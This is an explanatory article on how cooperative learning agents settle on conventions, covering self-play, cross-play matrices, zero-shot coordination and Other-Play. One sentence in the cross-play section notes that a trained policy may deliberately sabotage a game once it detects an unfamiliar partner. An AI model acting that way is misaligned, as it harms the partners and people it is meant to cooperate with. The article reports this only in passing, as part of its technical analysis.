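# Multiple coordination conventions in cooperative multi-agent learning

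## What a convention is and how a team comes to have one

In cooperative multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs (agents) learn by trial and error to do a task together, and all receive the same reward. Many such tasks have several good solutions, each of which works only if all the agents follow it. These solutions are called conventions. For example, traffic flows well if everyone keeps left or if everyone keeps right, but a driver who keeps left among drivers who keep right is dangerous, however skilled. Agents that learn together settle on one convention during training, often by accident, and can then fail badly when paired with an agent that settled on another.

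### Games with one shared payoff

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), Craig Boutilier proposed these games as a general model for teams of artificial agents. He discussed two ways a team can get its conventions. A designer can impose them, like traffic laws, or the agents can learn them.

A player's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. If one player follows π₁ and the other π₂, their return J(π₁, π₂) is the total reward they can expect over one play of the game, which is the same for both because they share the reward. A best response to π₂ is a policy π that maximises J(π, π₂). If each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can raise the return by changing policy alone.

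Two drivers who meet on a road get a return of 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they do not. Then J(left, left) = J(right, right) = 1 and J(left, right) = 0, so the game has two equilibria in which each driver always keeps to one side. In a common-payoff game, any pair of policies with the highest possible return is an equilibrium because no change of policy can raise the return. But an equilibrium need not have the highest possible return. Two friends may both prefer one café to another, yet if each expects the other to be at the worse café, neither gains by going to the better one alone.

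### Lewis's definition and its descendants

The standard philosophical treatment comes from David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), whose examples include driving lanes, two people rowing a boat, and a dropped telephone call. Lewis wanted to explain how a group can have a convention, such as a language, without ever having agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the definition in full. A regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if the following conditions hold, and if their holding is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

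1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants full conformity to R, provided that at most one person is out of line.
5. There is an alternative R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, and everyone would want full conformity to R′ if at most one person were out of line with that.

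Condition 4 makes a convention self-perpetuating. For example, if other drivers keep right, each driver wants to keep right too. Condition 5 makes a convention arbitrary, meaning that another one could have worked, though not necessarily as well.

*Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view in philosophy, but critics have challenged nearly every part of it. One objection, from Tyler Burge, matters a good deal for machines. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is surely still conventional, so the arbitrariness must lie in the situation rather than in anyone's beliefs. Similarly, a neural network can follow a convention of driving on the right without having expectations about other drivers, let alone common knowledge. Machine-learning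 researchers have mostly kept Lewis's coordination problem and its arbitrary solution and dropped the psychology, though in different ways.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) uses the loosest definition, in which a convention is any joint policy, meaning the full set of policies that a team's members follow. It reserves "equilibrium convention" for a joint policy that is also a Nash equilibrium. The earlier *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) requires every convention to be an equilibrium, and *NestRL* (2026) adopts this definition. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible if combining one player's policy from the first with the other players' policies from the second does not produce an equilibrium.

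An equilibrium does not have to meet all of Lewis's conditions for a convention. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Each hunter has their own payoff, so this is not a common-payoff game. Both hunting hares is an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich count this equilibrium as a convention, but it fails Lewis's condition 4 because a hare hunter does not care what the other hunter does.

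A more recent definition moves from single joint policies to sets. For Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, a convention is a collection of policies that work with each other. Two numbers make this exact: a small tolerance ε and a larger gap δ. If π and π′ belong to the same convention, then

J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε,

so that mixing them costs almost nothing compared with the weaker of the two playing with itself. If they belong to different conventions, then

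J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ,

so that mixing them costs a lot. The equilibrium test has no such sense of proportion. A mismatch that loses a hundredth of a point already makes two equilibria incompatible for Lerer and Peysakhovich, while a sensible ε would let it pass.

Under these inequalities, however, no policy can belong to two conventions, because its score when paired with itself would have to be δ lower than that same score. This excludes cases like a bilingual speaker. In a later version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues drop the two margins from the general definition and let the sets overlap. In their example, an English speaker and a French speaker belong to different conventions, and someone who speaks both languages belongs to both.

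For trained agents, the set view is the most useful of these because an agent needs to know which policies will work with a new partner. Two teams of drivers that both keep right but favour different routes have different joint policies, so a strict reading of the loosest definition would give them two conventions. But the teams could swap drivers without any problem, since the routes they favour may have no bearing on whether their policies work together.

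### Why self-play does not care which convention it finds

Most cooperative agents learn through self-play, which means training a policy with copies of itself or with the partner that is learning alongside it. The aim is a policy that attains

max J(π, π),

where the maximum runs over all policies π. Writing the same π twice does not force both players to do the same thing. Lewis's dropped telephone call needs one person to ring back and the other to wait, and both can follow the single rule "ring back if you placed the original call". An artificial agent that knows its role can do likewise.

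In the driving game, "keep left" and "keep right" each score 1 when paired with themselves, so both reach the maximum. The objective does not include J(left, right), the score that would matter when playing with a stranger. The choice between the two conventions therefore depends on something else, such as a network's random starting values or the random moves it tries early on.

Self-play became famous in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In two-player games of this kind, optimal policies are interchangeable, which is not guaranteed in cooperative games. A player can use an optimal policy from any equilibrium and lose nothing against an optimal opponent.

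Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten agents in a simulated traffic game. The agents moved about a grid and could see only their surroundings. Each earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers repeated the training 20 times. Some runs settled on the convention of driving on the left and others on driving on the right, although the rewards did not depend on the side of the road. When they placed an agent from one run among nine from another, it did well if the two runs had settled on the same side and worse if they had not.

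A game can have many more than two conventions. In a second game from the same paper, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks was the goal, using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and any of them works for a pair that shares it. Speakers and listeners from separate runs did poorly together.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

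Testing together policies that were trained separately is cross-play. If training falls into one of k incompatible conventions with equal probability, two separate runs match with probability 1/k, and the expected cross-play return is

(1/k) × (return when conventions match) + (1 − 1/k) × (return when they clash).

With k = 2, coordination fails about half the time. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that learn in self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Robots from separate runs would crash in half their encounters.

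A cross-play matrix lists the average return for every pairing of separately trained policies, so it shows more than the overall average does. In the invented example below, policies A, B, C and D come from four training runs on a driving game that differ only in their random seeds. A perfect score is 100.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 98 | 95 | 12 | 10 |
| **B** | 95 | 97 | 9 | 14 |
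| **C** | 12 | 9 | 96 | 94 |
| **D** | 10 | 14 | 94 | 99 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the self-play scores, which average 97.5, so all four runs look successful when judged by self-play alone. The other cells hold the cross-play scores, which average 39, although no single pairing scores close to that. The policies fall into two blocks. A and B score 95 together, C and D score 94, and every pairing across the blocks scores 14 or less. Under the inequalities of Sriraman and colleagues, with ε = 5 and δ = 50, A and B share one convention and C and D share another, though we can't tell from the matrix which pair keeps left.

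The blocks are visible in this table because compatible policies are listed next to each other. Policies from real training runs come in no particular order, and they can be harder to divide into groups. For example, A may work with B, and B with C, while A fails with C. In their later version, Sriraman and colleagues used an algorithm to group policies with similar rows, though someone still has to choose the number of groups.

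A low cross-play score does not prove that two policies follow different conventions. Suppose a fifth policy, E, scores 20 with itself and about 15 with everyone else. E's low score on the diagonal shows that it drives badly, not that it has a rival convention. Other causes can lower cross-play scores even when the diagonal scores are high. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) distinguish true incompatibility from poor training and from brittleness, where a policy plays well with itself but fails in situations that never arose in training, perhaps because a new partner brakes slightly later than the old one did. A policy that was rewarded in training for failing with strangers may also sabotage the game once it detects one.

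The shape of the matrix can help distinguish different conventions from brittle policies, but it isn't always enough. Suppose ten runs of the landmark game were each equally likely to end in any of the 6,840 languages. The chance that any two of the ten shared a language would be under 1%, so the matrix would almost certainly show ten high scores on the diagonal and low ones everywhere else. Ten brittle policies that all followed the same convention could produce the same pattern. Telling the cases apart requires looking at what the policies do, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did when they averaged the agents' movements at each point of the grid and saw which side of the road they used. High scores can also be misleading, since a policy that can follow either convention will do well with partners from both blocks.

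### Two ways to meet a stranger

One line of research on unfamiliar partners is called ad hoc teamwork. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed the problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. An agent must cooperate with teammates it has not met, and no one can work out a team strategy beforehand. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the usual assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and teammates who are also trying to cooperate. The teammates can be of any origin, and the agent often learns about them as it plays. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language models, testing whether they can work together in ordinary language without shared training or an agreed protocol.

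Zero-shot coordination, in its strict sense, is narrower. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several designers who each build agents for games that nobody can name in advance. The designers can agree on a learning method but not on the policies it produces, and the agents have no time to adjust their policies when they meet. Both sides have therefore trained for such a meeting. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, say that partners in zero-shot coordination come from the same training algorithm, while ad hoc teammates may come from different ones. But *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) treats the two terms as near-synonyms, and many papers use "zero-shot" for any first meeting, including one with a person.

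Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination call for different policies. In ad hoc teamwork the teammates are given, so the natural goal is a best response to a set of likely partners, meaning the policy with the highest average return across them. This policy may earn less with any one partner than a policy specialized for that partner, because it spends part of the game finding out whom it is playing with. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that partners trained by self-play may be poorly suited to coordination. In zero-shot coordination the training method shapes both players, so both can avoid choices that a stranger could not predict. The choice between left and right in the driving game is an example, because swapping them leaves the game unchanged (a symmetry).

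Hu, Lerer and colleagues considered autonomous vehicles from several firms, which would have to interact daily in unfamiliar traffic situations. The firms could in principle agree on a training method, but they could not retrain the people already on the road. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that a car could learn in simulation never to crash into the cars it trained with, then drive on the wrong side of the road in the society it enters.

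The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when a person joins a machine's team. Sarkar and colleagues describe an artificial cook that has learned to expect its partner to bring onions from the right. A person who brings them from the left is doing nothing wrong, but the cook has never encountered this and may not react properly. Dizdarević and colleagues consider such rigid conventions a safety risk where people cannot adapt to the machine. General robustness does not solve the problem, because a policy can tolerate random noise and still fail when its partner's convention changes, as Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

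## Two-player payoff tables: how learning picks one solution among several

The driving game is small enough to solve by hand, so we can see exactly what decides between left and right when the reward does not. With the two sides of the road renamed A and B, its payoff table is:

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | 0 | 1 |

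### Following the gradient

Let p be the probability that player 1 picks A, and q the probability that player 2 does. The players choose independently, so they both pick A with probability pq and both pick B with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected return is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq.

Gradient ascent, a standard training method, changes p and q in small steps, each in the direction that raises J. The slopes are

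∂J/∂p = 2q − 1 and ∂J/∂q = 2p − 1.

Player 1's slope depends only on what player 2 does: p rises if player 2 picks A more than half the time and falls if player 2 picks it less than half the time. When both players favour A, each therefore makes the other more likely to pick A. When they favour different actions, p and q move towards each other, and the result depends on whose preference is stronger. The two slopes add up to 2(p + q − 1), so if both players learn at the same rate, p + q grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The gap between p and q closes because the slopes differ by −2(p − q). The team ends at "both A" if p + q starts above 1 and at "both B" if it starts below.

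Suppose p starts at 0.9 and q at 0.2, which add up to 1.1. At first p falls and q rises. By the time q reaches 0.5, p has fallen only to about 0.76, so player 2 keeps moving towards A, and player 1 reverses direction and moves towards A too.

Learning that starts exactly on the line p + q = 1 leads to p = q = ½, where both slopes are zero and the team wins half its games. This third equilibrium is unstable. Practical learners estimate the slopes from sampled games, and small sampling errors are enough to push them off the line. Neural networks usually produce a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities. This conversion slows learning when p or q is close to 0 or 1, but the same line still separates the two outcomes.

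If p and q start at uniformly random values, their sum exceeds 1 with probability 1/2. Two separately trained teams therefore match half the time, as in the cross-play formula with k = 2.

Even when one solution pays more, the random starting point still determines which one the players learn. If "both A" pays 2 instead of 1, then J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), player 1's slope becomes 3q − 1, and the dividing line moves to p + q = ⅔. The starting points below that line form a triangle of area 2/9, so about 22% of random starts still lead to "both B", which pays half as much as "both A".

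### Conventions by decree and by experience

In his 1996 paper, Boutilier described a way for agents to choose the same solution without relying on chance. The designer fixes an order for the players and for each player's actions. Every agent then lists the joint actions with the highest return, sorts them in dictionary order, and plays its part in the first one. In the matching game, the list contains "both A" and "both B", and A comes first, so everyone plays A.

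This rule requires no messages or practice, but every agent must use the same orderings and agree on which joint actions belong on the list. One designer can easily arrange this within a team, but the rule doesn't help the team coordinate with an agent whose designer put B first.

Players can instead learn a convention by playing repeatedly with the same partner. In fictitious play, an old model from game theory, each player counts how often the partner has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the partner's policy, and plays a best response, breaking ties at random. In the matching game, the players may choose different actions for a while. Once a match on A puts A ahead in both players' counts, both play A again, and every further round adds to its lead.

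Fictitious players know the payoff table. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied agents that have to discover it. Their agents used a simple form of Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth. After taking the action and receiving a reward r, the agent updates the estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)),

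where the learning rate λ sets how far one new result moves the estimate.

The paper compares two kinds of agent. An independent learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions and ignores its partner. A joint-action learner keeps an estimate for each combination of the two players' actions, along with a count of the partner's past actions.

Claus and Boutilier first tried both on the matching game, with 10 points for a match. If two independent learners act at random, their estimates for both actions approach 5, because the other agent matches either action half the time. The learners then have no reason to prefer either action. The agents therefore chose actions with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where the "temperature" T starts high and gradually falls. Early choices are almost random, and later ones increasingly favour the action with the higher estimate. Pairs of independent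 learners coordinated quickly this way. Over 100 trials, they reached each of the two equilibria about half the time, as the gradient calculation predicts.

The joint-action learners had much more information but were only slightly faster. To choose its own action, a joint-action learner weights the value of each combination of actions by how often the partner has played its part of it. If the partner has picked A in 70% of rounds, A is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. An independent learner that averages its own rewards from A gets roughly the same number without tracking the partner's actions.

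### Why a safe but worse solution can win

Claus and Boutilier then added a third action for each player and a penalty k, which is zero or negative:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **b2** | k | 0 | 10 |

Two equilibria have a payoff of 10 and one has a payoff of 2. Early in training the partner is still acting almost at random, so an agent that plays a0 averages (10 + k)/3, while one that plays a1 averages ⅔. The safe action, a1, therefore has the higher average whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, a0 averages −30, and the agents almost certainly settle on a1 and b1. After that, neither can gain by changing alone. The closer k was to zero, the more often the learners found one of the equilibria with a payoff of 10.

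The difficulty comes from having two good conventions, because the players incur the penalty when one follows the first and the other follows the second. If we delete a2 and b2 from the table, a0 averages 5 against a random partner and a1 averages only 1, so the better solution has an advantage from the start, whatever the value of k.

A second table, the climbing game, has a single best outcome:

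| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Here a0, a1, b0 and b1 all have poor average payoffs against a random partner. The learners began with a2 and b2, for 5 points. The second player then switched to b1, which gives 6 against a2. The first player responded by switching to a1, which gives 7 against b1, and the pair stayed there. To reach 11, both players would have to switch together, because the team loses 30 if either makes that switch alone.

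Claus and Boutilier also give conditions under which both kinds of learner settle on some equilibrium with probability approaching 1. For instance, the agents must keep trying every action while exploring less and less. The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium will be a good one. Declining exploration also slows changes late in learning, and a joint-action learner that has seen its partner repeat one action for hundreds of rounds needs a lot of contrary evidence before it expects a different one.

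Optimism is one possible remedy, but it did badly in preliminary experiments with the penalty game at k = −10. An optimistic agent values each action by its best possible payoff and ignores the penalties. Both a0 and a2 have a best payoff of 10, so an agent that doesn't consider its partner's habits has no basis for choosing between them. If each player picks one of the two at random, they gain 10 in half the rounds and lose 10 in the other half.

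A modified rule multiplied the best result by the estimated probability that the partner would make the matching choice. Agents using this rule reached one of the good equilibria every time. Agents using a rule that combined the optimistic value with the ordinary expected value did too, and they earned more during learning. Optimism keeps agents away from the safe but worse solution, but they still need some expectation about the partner to choose between two equally good ones.

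### Matching without shared names

Boutilier's dictionary rule assumes that the players use the same names for the actions. Without shared names, "play A" and "play the first action" have no common meaning. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) asked how players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game when they are unsure how their partners will respond to multiple equilibria.

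The players' strategies are restricted to treat two actions alike if nothing has yet distinguished them, and to be identical if nothing distinguishes the players. In the first round of a two-action game, each player can therefore only toss a coin. After a mismatch, exactly one of them has to switch for their actions to match in the next round. If each switches with probability s, the chance that only one does is 2s(1 − s), which reaches its maximum of ½ at s = ½. They should therefore toss a coin again in every round until they match, which takes two rounds on average. The match sets a precedent by distinguishing one pair of actions from the rest, and the players can repeat that pair for as long as the game lasts.

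In *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, Goyal and Janssen (1996) describe a matching game with three actions. The players match in the first round with probability ⅓. If they miss, both rule out the two actions just played and choose the remaining one, so they are certain to match in the second round. The average wait is 5/3 rounds, which is shorter than with two actions. The third action helps because a miss leaves one action unplayed, and both players can identify it, whereas a miss with two actions gives them no way to single one out. Still, according to *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021), matching games as a class have the longest optimal waiting times of all two-player games in which the players either win or lose together.

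Goyal and Janssen doubt that rational players can learn to coordinate from past play unless they already share a convention. Suppose two players match for the first time. They could then repeat the same actions, or alternate between that pair and the other matching pair. Either plan would succeed in every later round if both players followed it, but a player who repeats will fail to match a partner who alternates. The players cannot work out which plan to follow from any finite run of successes, because the run always fits more than one rule for what comes next. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players can treat the past as a precedent only if they share a convention about what counts as following it.

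They allow a few exceptions. In the three-action game the best strategy is unique, so players who each look for the best plan for the pair will find the same one. Bhaskar (1997) reaches a similar view of pure coordination games in *Breaking the Symmetry*, where choosing among many possible conventions is itself a coordination problem. A slight conflict of interest between the players can help, because it often leaves only one optimal convention.

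Claus and Boutilier's learning agents don't face this regress because their designers gave both of them the same learning rule, which repeats actions that have worked. This shared rule is the higher-level convention that Goyal and Janssen say must exist. Zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, including the Other-Play method, also assumes that the designers have agreed on how to train their agents.

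People seem to manage the simple case quite well. *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, by Ballard and Boosey, tested 266 participants in a game where each player had two "platforms" and did not know which of them was compatible with which of the partner's. In each round, players could stay, switch, or set a probability of switching. In the version where compatible platforms always succeeded, players who know they are mismatched should in theory switch with probability 50% when switching is free, 46% when it costs 10 points and 40% when it costs 30. Participants' average choices were close to these figures.

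In theory, participants should not switch once they have matched, and their average switching probability after a match was only slightly above zero. But when switching was free, only 13 of 28 participants chose zero every time they knew they were matched. Nonzero choices after a match became less common with experience.

Ballard and Boosey also give an example of an ambiguous precedent. If only one player switches and the pair ends up mismatched, that player could be expected to switch back, or the partner could be expected to switch because the first player has already paid for one switch.

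*An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) reports evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited both the mental effort required and the information available. Irrelevant information and complexity hindered learning, and people did not always use the optimal strategy even when there was only one. This weakens the three-action exception, at least for human players, because they may not find the unique optimal strategy.

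Finding the best plan is also not enough if the partner may have missed it. In *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, Blume and Gneezy (2010) had pairs of people choose among the five equal sectors of a disk, two black and three white, and paid them only if they chose the same sector. The experimenters turned and flipped the disk at random between players, so nobody could rely on "top" or "left". In one arrangement, a single white sector lay between the two black ones. It was the only sector that could be told apart from all the others, so two players who both noticed this could be sure of matching. If they noticed only the colours, their best plan was for both to pick black and match half the time.

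With that arrangement, 23 of 60 people picked the unique sector on their first try with a partner. In a separate group, people played against themselves, choosing twice with the disk shuffled in between, and 18 of 30 picked it both times. Some of those who failed had evidently not noticed the sector. Blume and Gneezy attribute the rest of the difference to people who noticed it but doubted that their partner would.

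### Can one policy hold several conventions?

All the learners above end up with one solution and lose the others. A designer might prefer a team that keeps several, for example to give another agent more varied partners to train with. Suppose we have two perfect teams for the matching game, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. The simplest way to combine them is to average their policies player by player. Each player then picks A half the time, which is the fragile equilibrium p = q = ½ from the gradient calculation, and the new team wins half its games.

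*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works through this problem in the XOR game, the matching game with one player's labels swapped, so the team wins if the two actions differ. Its perfect solutions are (A, B) and (B, A). A team that played each of these half the time would never play (A, A) or (B, B).

No pair of independent choices can do that. Let p and q again be the two players' probabilities of picking A. To rule out (A, A), we need pq = 0, so one player must never pick A. To rule out (B, B), we need (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0, so one player must always pick A. The only ways to satisfy both are p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 1, which are the two original solutions. If either player randomises, the team loses some games.

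The same holds for more players. In the permutation game, n players each choose one of n actions and win only if all their choices differ. There are n! perfect solutions, one for each way of assigning the actions to the players, so four players have 24. If we average these 24 solutions player by player, everyone chooses uniformly at random, and only 24 of the 256 possible combinations win, or about 9%. A two-player team that mixes solutions this way wins half its games, and the win rate falls as the team grows.

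The 2022 paper states the limit in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a team's joint action is. The best independent policy in the permutation game has zero entropy, so it always plays the same combination. An even mix of all the solutions would have an entropy of log n!.

To get the mixture, the paper has the players choose in sequence. It calls such a policy auto-regressive, and for two players it has the form

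π(a₁, a₂) = π(a₁) π(a₂ | a₁).

Player 1 chooses freely, and player 2's choice depends on what player 1 chose. In the XOR game, player 1 can pick an action at random and player 2 can take the other. In the permutation game, each player in turn picks at random from the actions that nobody has taken yet. All n! solutions are then equally likely, and the team never loses.

The drawback is that later players have to know the earlier choices before they act. The paper acknowledges this and describes its method as a minimal approximation of centralised learning that goes beyond the usual setting, in which each agent acts on its own observations. If player 2 sees player 1's move, the sequence also helps outside the training team, because a second player who has learned to take the remaining action will win with any stranger who moves first. If the moves are simultaneous, the players need some other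 common signal, such as a coin toss that both can see. That signal does not make it easier to play with a stranger who has not learned to use it.

### Records that mix conventions

The same averaging happens unintentionally when agents learn from recorded games instead of from play. Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 matching games, 500 from a team that always plays A and 500 from a team that always plays B, so every game is a win. The company trains a new agent for each seat to imitate how often players in that seat chose each action. Both agents learn to pick A half the time, so together they lose half their games. More logs of the same kind would only make the estimate of one half more precise.

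One fix is to have each agent play the most common action in its seat instead of copying the frequencies. If 700 of the games were "both A", this would raise the success rate from 58% to 100%. But it can fail when the conventions overlap. Suppose 40% of the logged games are (A, A), 30% are (B, C) and 30% are (B, D), and only these three combinations win. The most common action is B in the first seat (60%) and A in the second (40%), so the new team will play (B, A) every time, which never appears in the logs and always loses.

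Learning from the rewards does not solve the problem either. In the original logs, every A and every B earned 1 point, for both players, so an independent learner assigns both actions the maximum value. In live play, it would soon encounter mismatches that scored zero, which would push it towards one action. The logs contain no mismatches, so it cannot learn from them that the two players' actions must match.

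A joint-action learner is better placed because it can tell that "both A" and "both B" each have a payoff of 1, but it still has to guess the values of the two unrecorded combinations. If it generalises from the recorded successes, it will overrate the mismatches. If it assumes that unrecorded combinations are bad, it will get this table right, but in a larger task the same assumption would rule out good combinations that neither team tried. Even with the right table, the agents still have to choose between two equally good solutions. The company controls both agents, so it can settle the choice by imposing Boutilier's fixed ordering.

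The company could also keep both conventions by fitting the sequential form to the logs. Player 1 would learn to choose A or B with equal probability and player 2 would learn to copy that choice, which reproduces the recorded games exactly as long as player 2 can see the first move. Alternatively, the company could record which team produced each game, then either train on only one team's games or give both agents the same team label at the start of each game so that they follow the same convention.

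## The lever game: coordinating without agreed labels

Two strangers stand in front of ten identical levers. Each pulls one without seeing the other's choice, and they share 1 point if they pull the same lever. They have no common names for the levers, which rules out Boutilier's dictionary rule, and they play only once, so they cannot rely on precedent. Each can only pick at random, so they match with probability 0.1.

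Hu and colleagues then change one lever so that a match on it pays 0.9 instead of 1. If two strangers each choose at random among the other nine, their expected payoff is 1/9, or about 0.11. If they both choose the odd lever, they get 0.9, and they can coordinate on it because it is the only one they can both single out.

Self-play steers agents away from this solution because a pair that always pulls the same ordinary lever scores 1 with itself, while a pair that pulls the odd lever scores only 0.9. Across 30 training runs, self-play agents learned to score 1 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs. Agents trained with Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, scored 0.9 with both.

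The odd lever is a good choice only if the partner is also designed to play with unfamiliar partners. Self-play agents never pull it, so choosing it earns nothing with them. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a best response to a population of self-play agents would pick one of the nine ordinary levers and earn 1/9 on average.

### What counts as a symmetry

The nine ordinary levers are interchangeable, and the definition of a symmetry makes this precise. A symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling of the game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules unchanged. Let P be the probability that the players' actions a move the game from state s to state s′, R the reward, and O the probability that player i observes o. Then φ is a symmetry if

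P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s),

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i)

in every case. Any reordering of the nine ordinary levers passes this test, which gives 9! = 362,880 symmetries, including the one that changes nothing. Swapping the odd lever with an ordinary one fails, because a match would then pay a different amount. Hu and colleagues also give the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the middle. Flipping the room from left to right is a symmetry as long as "move left" and "move right" swap as well.

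A symmetry can also relabel a policy. If τ is everything a player has seen and done so far, the relabelled policy φ(π) satisfies

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ).

For example, if φ swaps levers 1 and 2, it turns "pull lever 1" into "pull lever 2".

### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-Play looks for the policy that does best when the partner may have broken the symmetries differently:

max over π of the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

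where the average gives every symmetry φ the same weight. Suppose both players' policy is "pull lever 1". The relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine ordinary levers equally often, so this policy scores 1/9. "Pull the odd lever" scores 0.9, because no symmetry moves that lever. Mixing the two doesn't help. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability x and lever 1 otherwise, the score is 0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9, which is highest at x = 1.

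The objective relabels only one player, but Hu and colleagues prove that it equals the return when both players independently use random relabellings of their policies. The proof needs two facts. First, relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, just as two drivers who keep left do as well as two who keep right. Second, following a random symmetry with any fixed one gives another random symmetry, just as cutting a well-shuffled pack leaves it well shuffled. Therefore, averaging over φ₁ and φ₂,

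J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) = J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂))) = J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)).

The first step applies φ₁ to both players. The second replaces the combination of φ₁ and φ₂ with a single random symmetry, which is valid only because we are averaging.

To implement Other-Play, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent at the start of each training game. It uses that symmetry to relabel the game the agent sees, then translates the agent's chosen action back to the original labels. One agent's lever 3 may be lever 7 in the real game, while its partner's lever 3 is lever 5. Only the odd lever keeps the same label for both. The learning algorithm does not change, so Other-Play can be added to any self-play method.

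### Is it the best rule for every designer?

Hu and colleagues claim that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other equilibrium pair of learning rules earns more. They argue that without agreed labels, a learning rule cannot favour one relabelling of a policy over another. Whatever policy π it finds, it was equally likely to find any relabelled version of π, so two designers who use the rule can expect to earn the Other-Play score of π. Other-Play picks the policy with the highest such score.

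The conclusion depends heavily on the levers having no agreed labels. If the designers number the levers the same way, two agents following Boutilier's rule both choose the first ordinary lever and score a full point, more than the 0.9 they get with Other-Play. Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which Hu and colleagues assume is given.

Treutlein and colleagues found another gap, which remains even if we grant both assumptions. The proof assumes that the Other-Play objective has only one best policy. Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. A match earns 1, a mismatch loses 1, and each player sees what the other pulled before the second round. Treutlein and colleagues also count swapping the players as a symmetry, so the players cannot agree on which of them will switch after a mismatch.

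As in Haller and Crawford's game, the players can only choose at random until they match, so their expected score in the first round is 0. After a match, they can both repeat their levers or both switch, and either plan guarantees another point. "Repeat" and "switch" therefore both have the highest possible Other-Play score, 0.5. But a repeater paired with a switcher always fails to match in the round after a match, for an expected total of −0.5. Because a symmetry stays the same from round to round, no relabelling of the levers turns one plan into the other, so Other-Play never trains a repeater to deal with a switcher. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate training runs produced both plans.

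Goyal and Janssen found this ambiguity in precedents. A third lever would remove it here, because "switch" would then leave two levers to choose from.

### What tie-breaking adds

Treutlein and colleagues fix Other-Play by adding a tie-breaking function, which ranks the policies with the best Other-Play score so that every designer picks the same one. For example, the function could favour "repeat", the policy in which a player's actions are more strongly correlated.

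The general version of Treutlein and colleagues' tie-breaking method first replaces labels by order of appearance, so the first lever pulled becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1. A neural network with fixed random weights then assigns a number to each possible course of play. A policy's rank is the average of these numbers over the games it plays. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the highest-ranked one. With up to 32 policies to choose from, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical maximum. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal when designers share a learning algorithm but no labels.

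However, they do not regard this as a real solution. To rank policies identically, the designers must use the same random network, and if they can agree on something so arbitrary, they could almost as easily agree on which side of the road to drive on.

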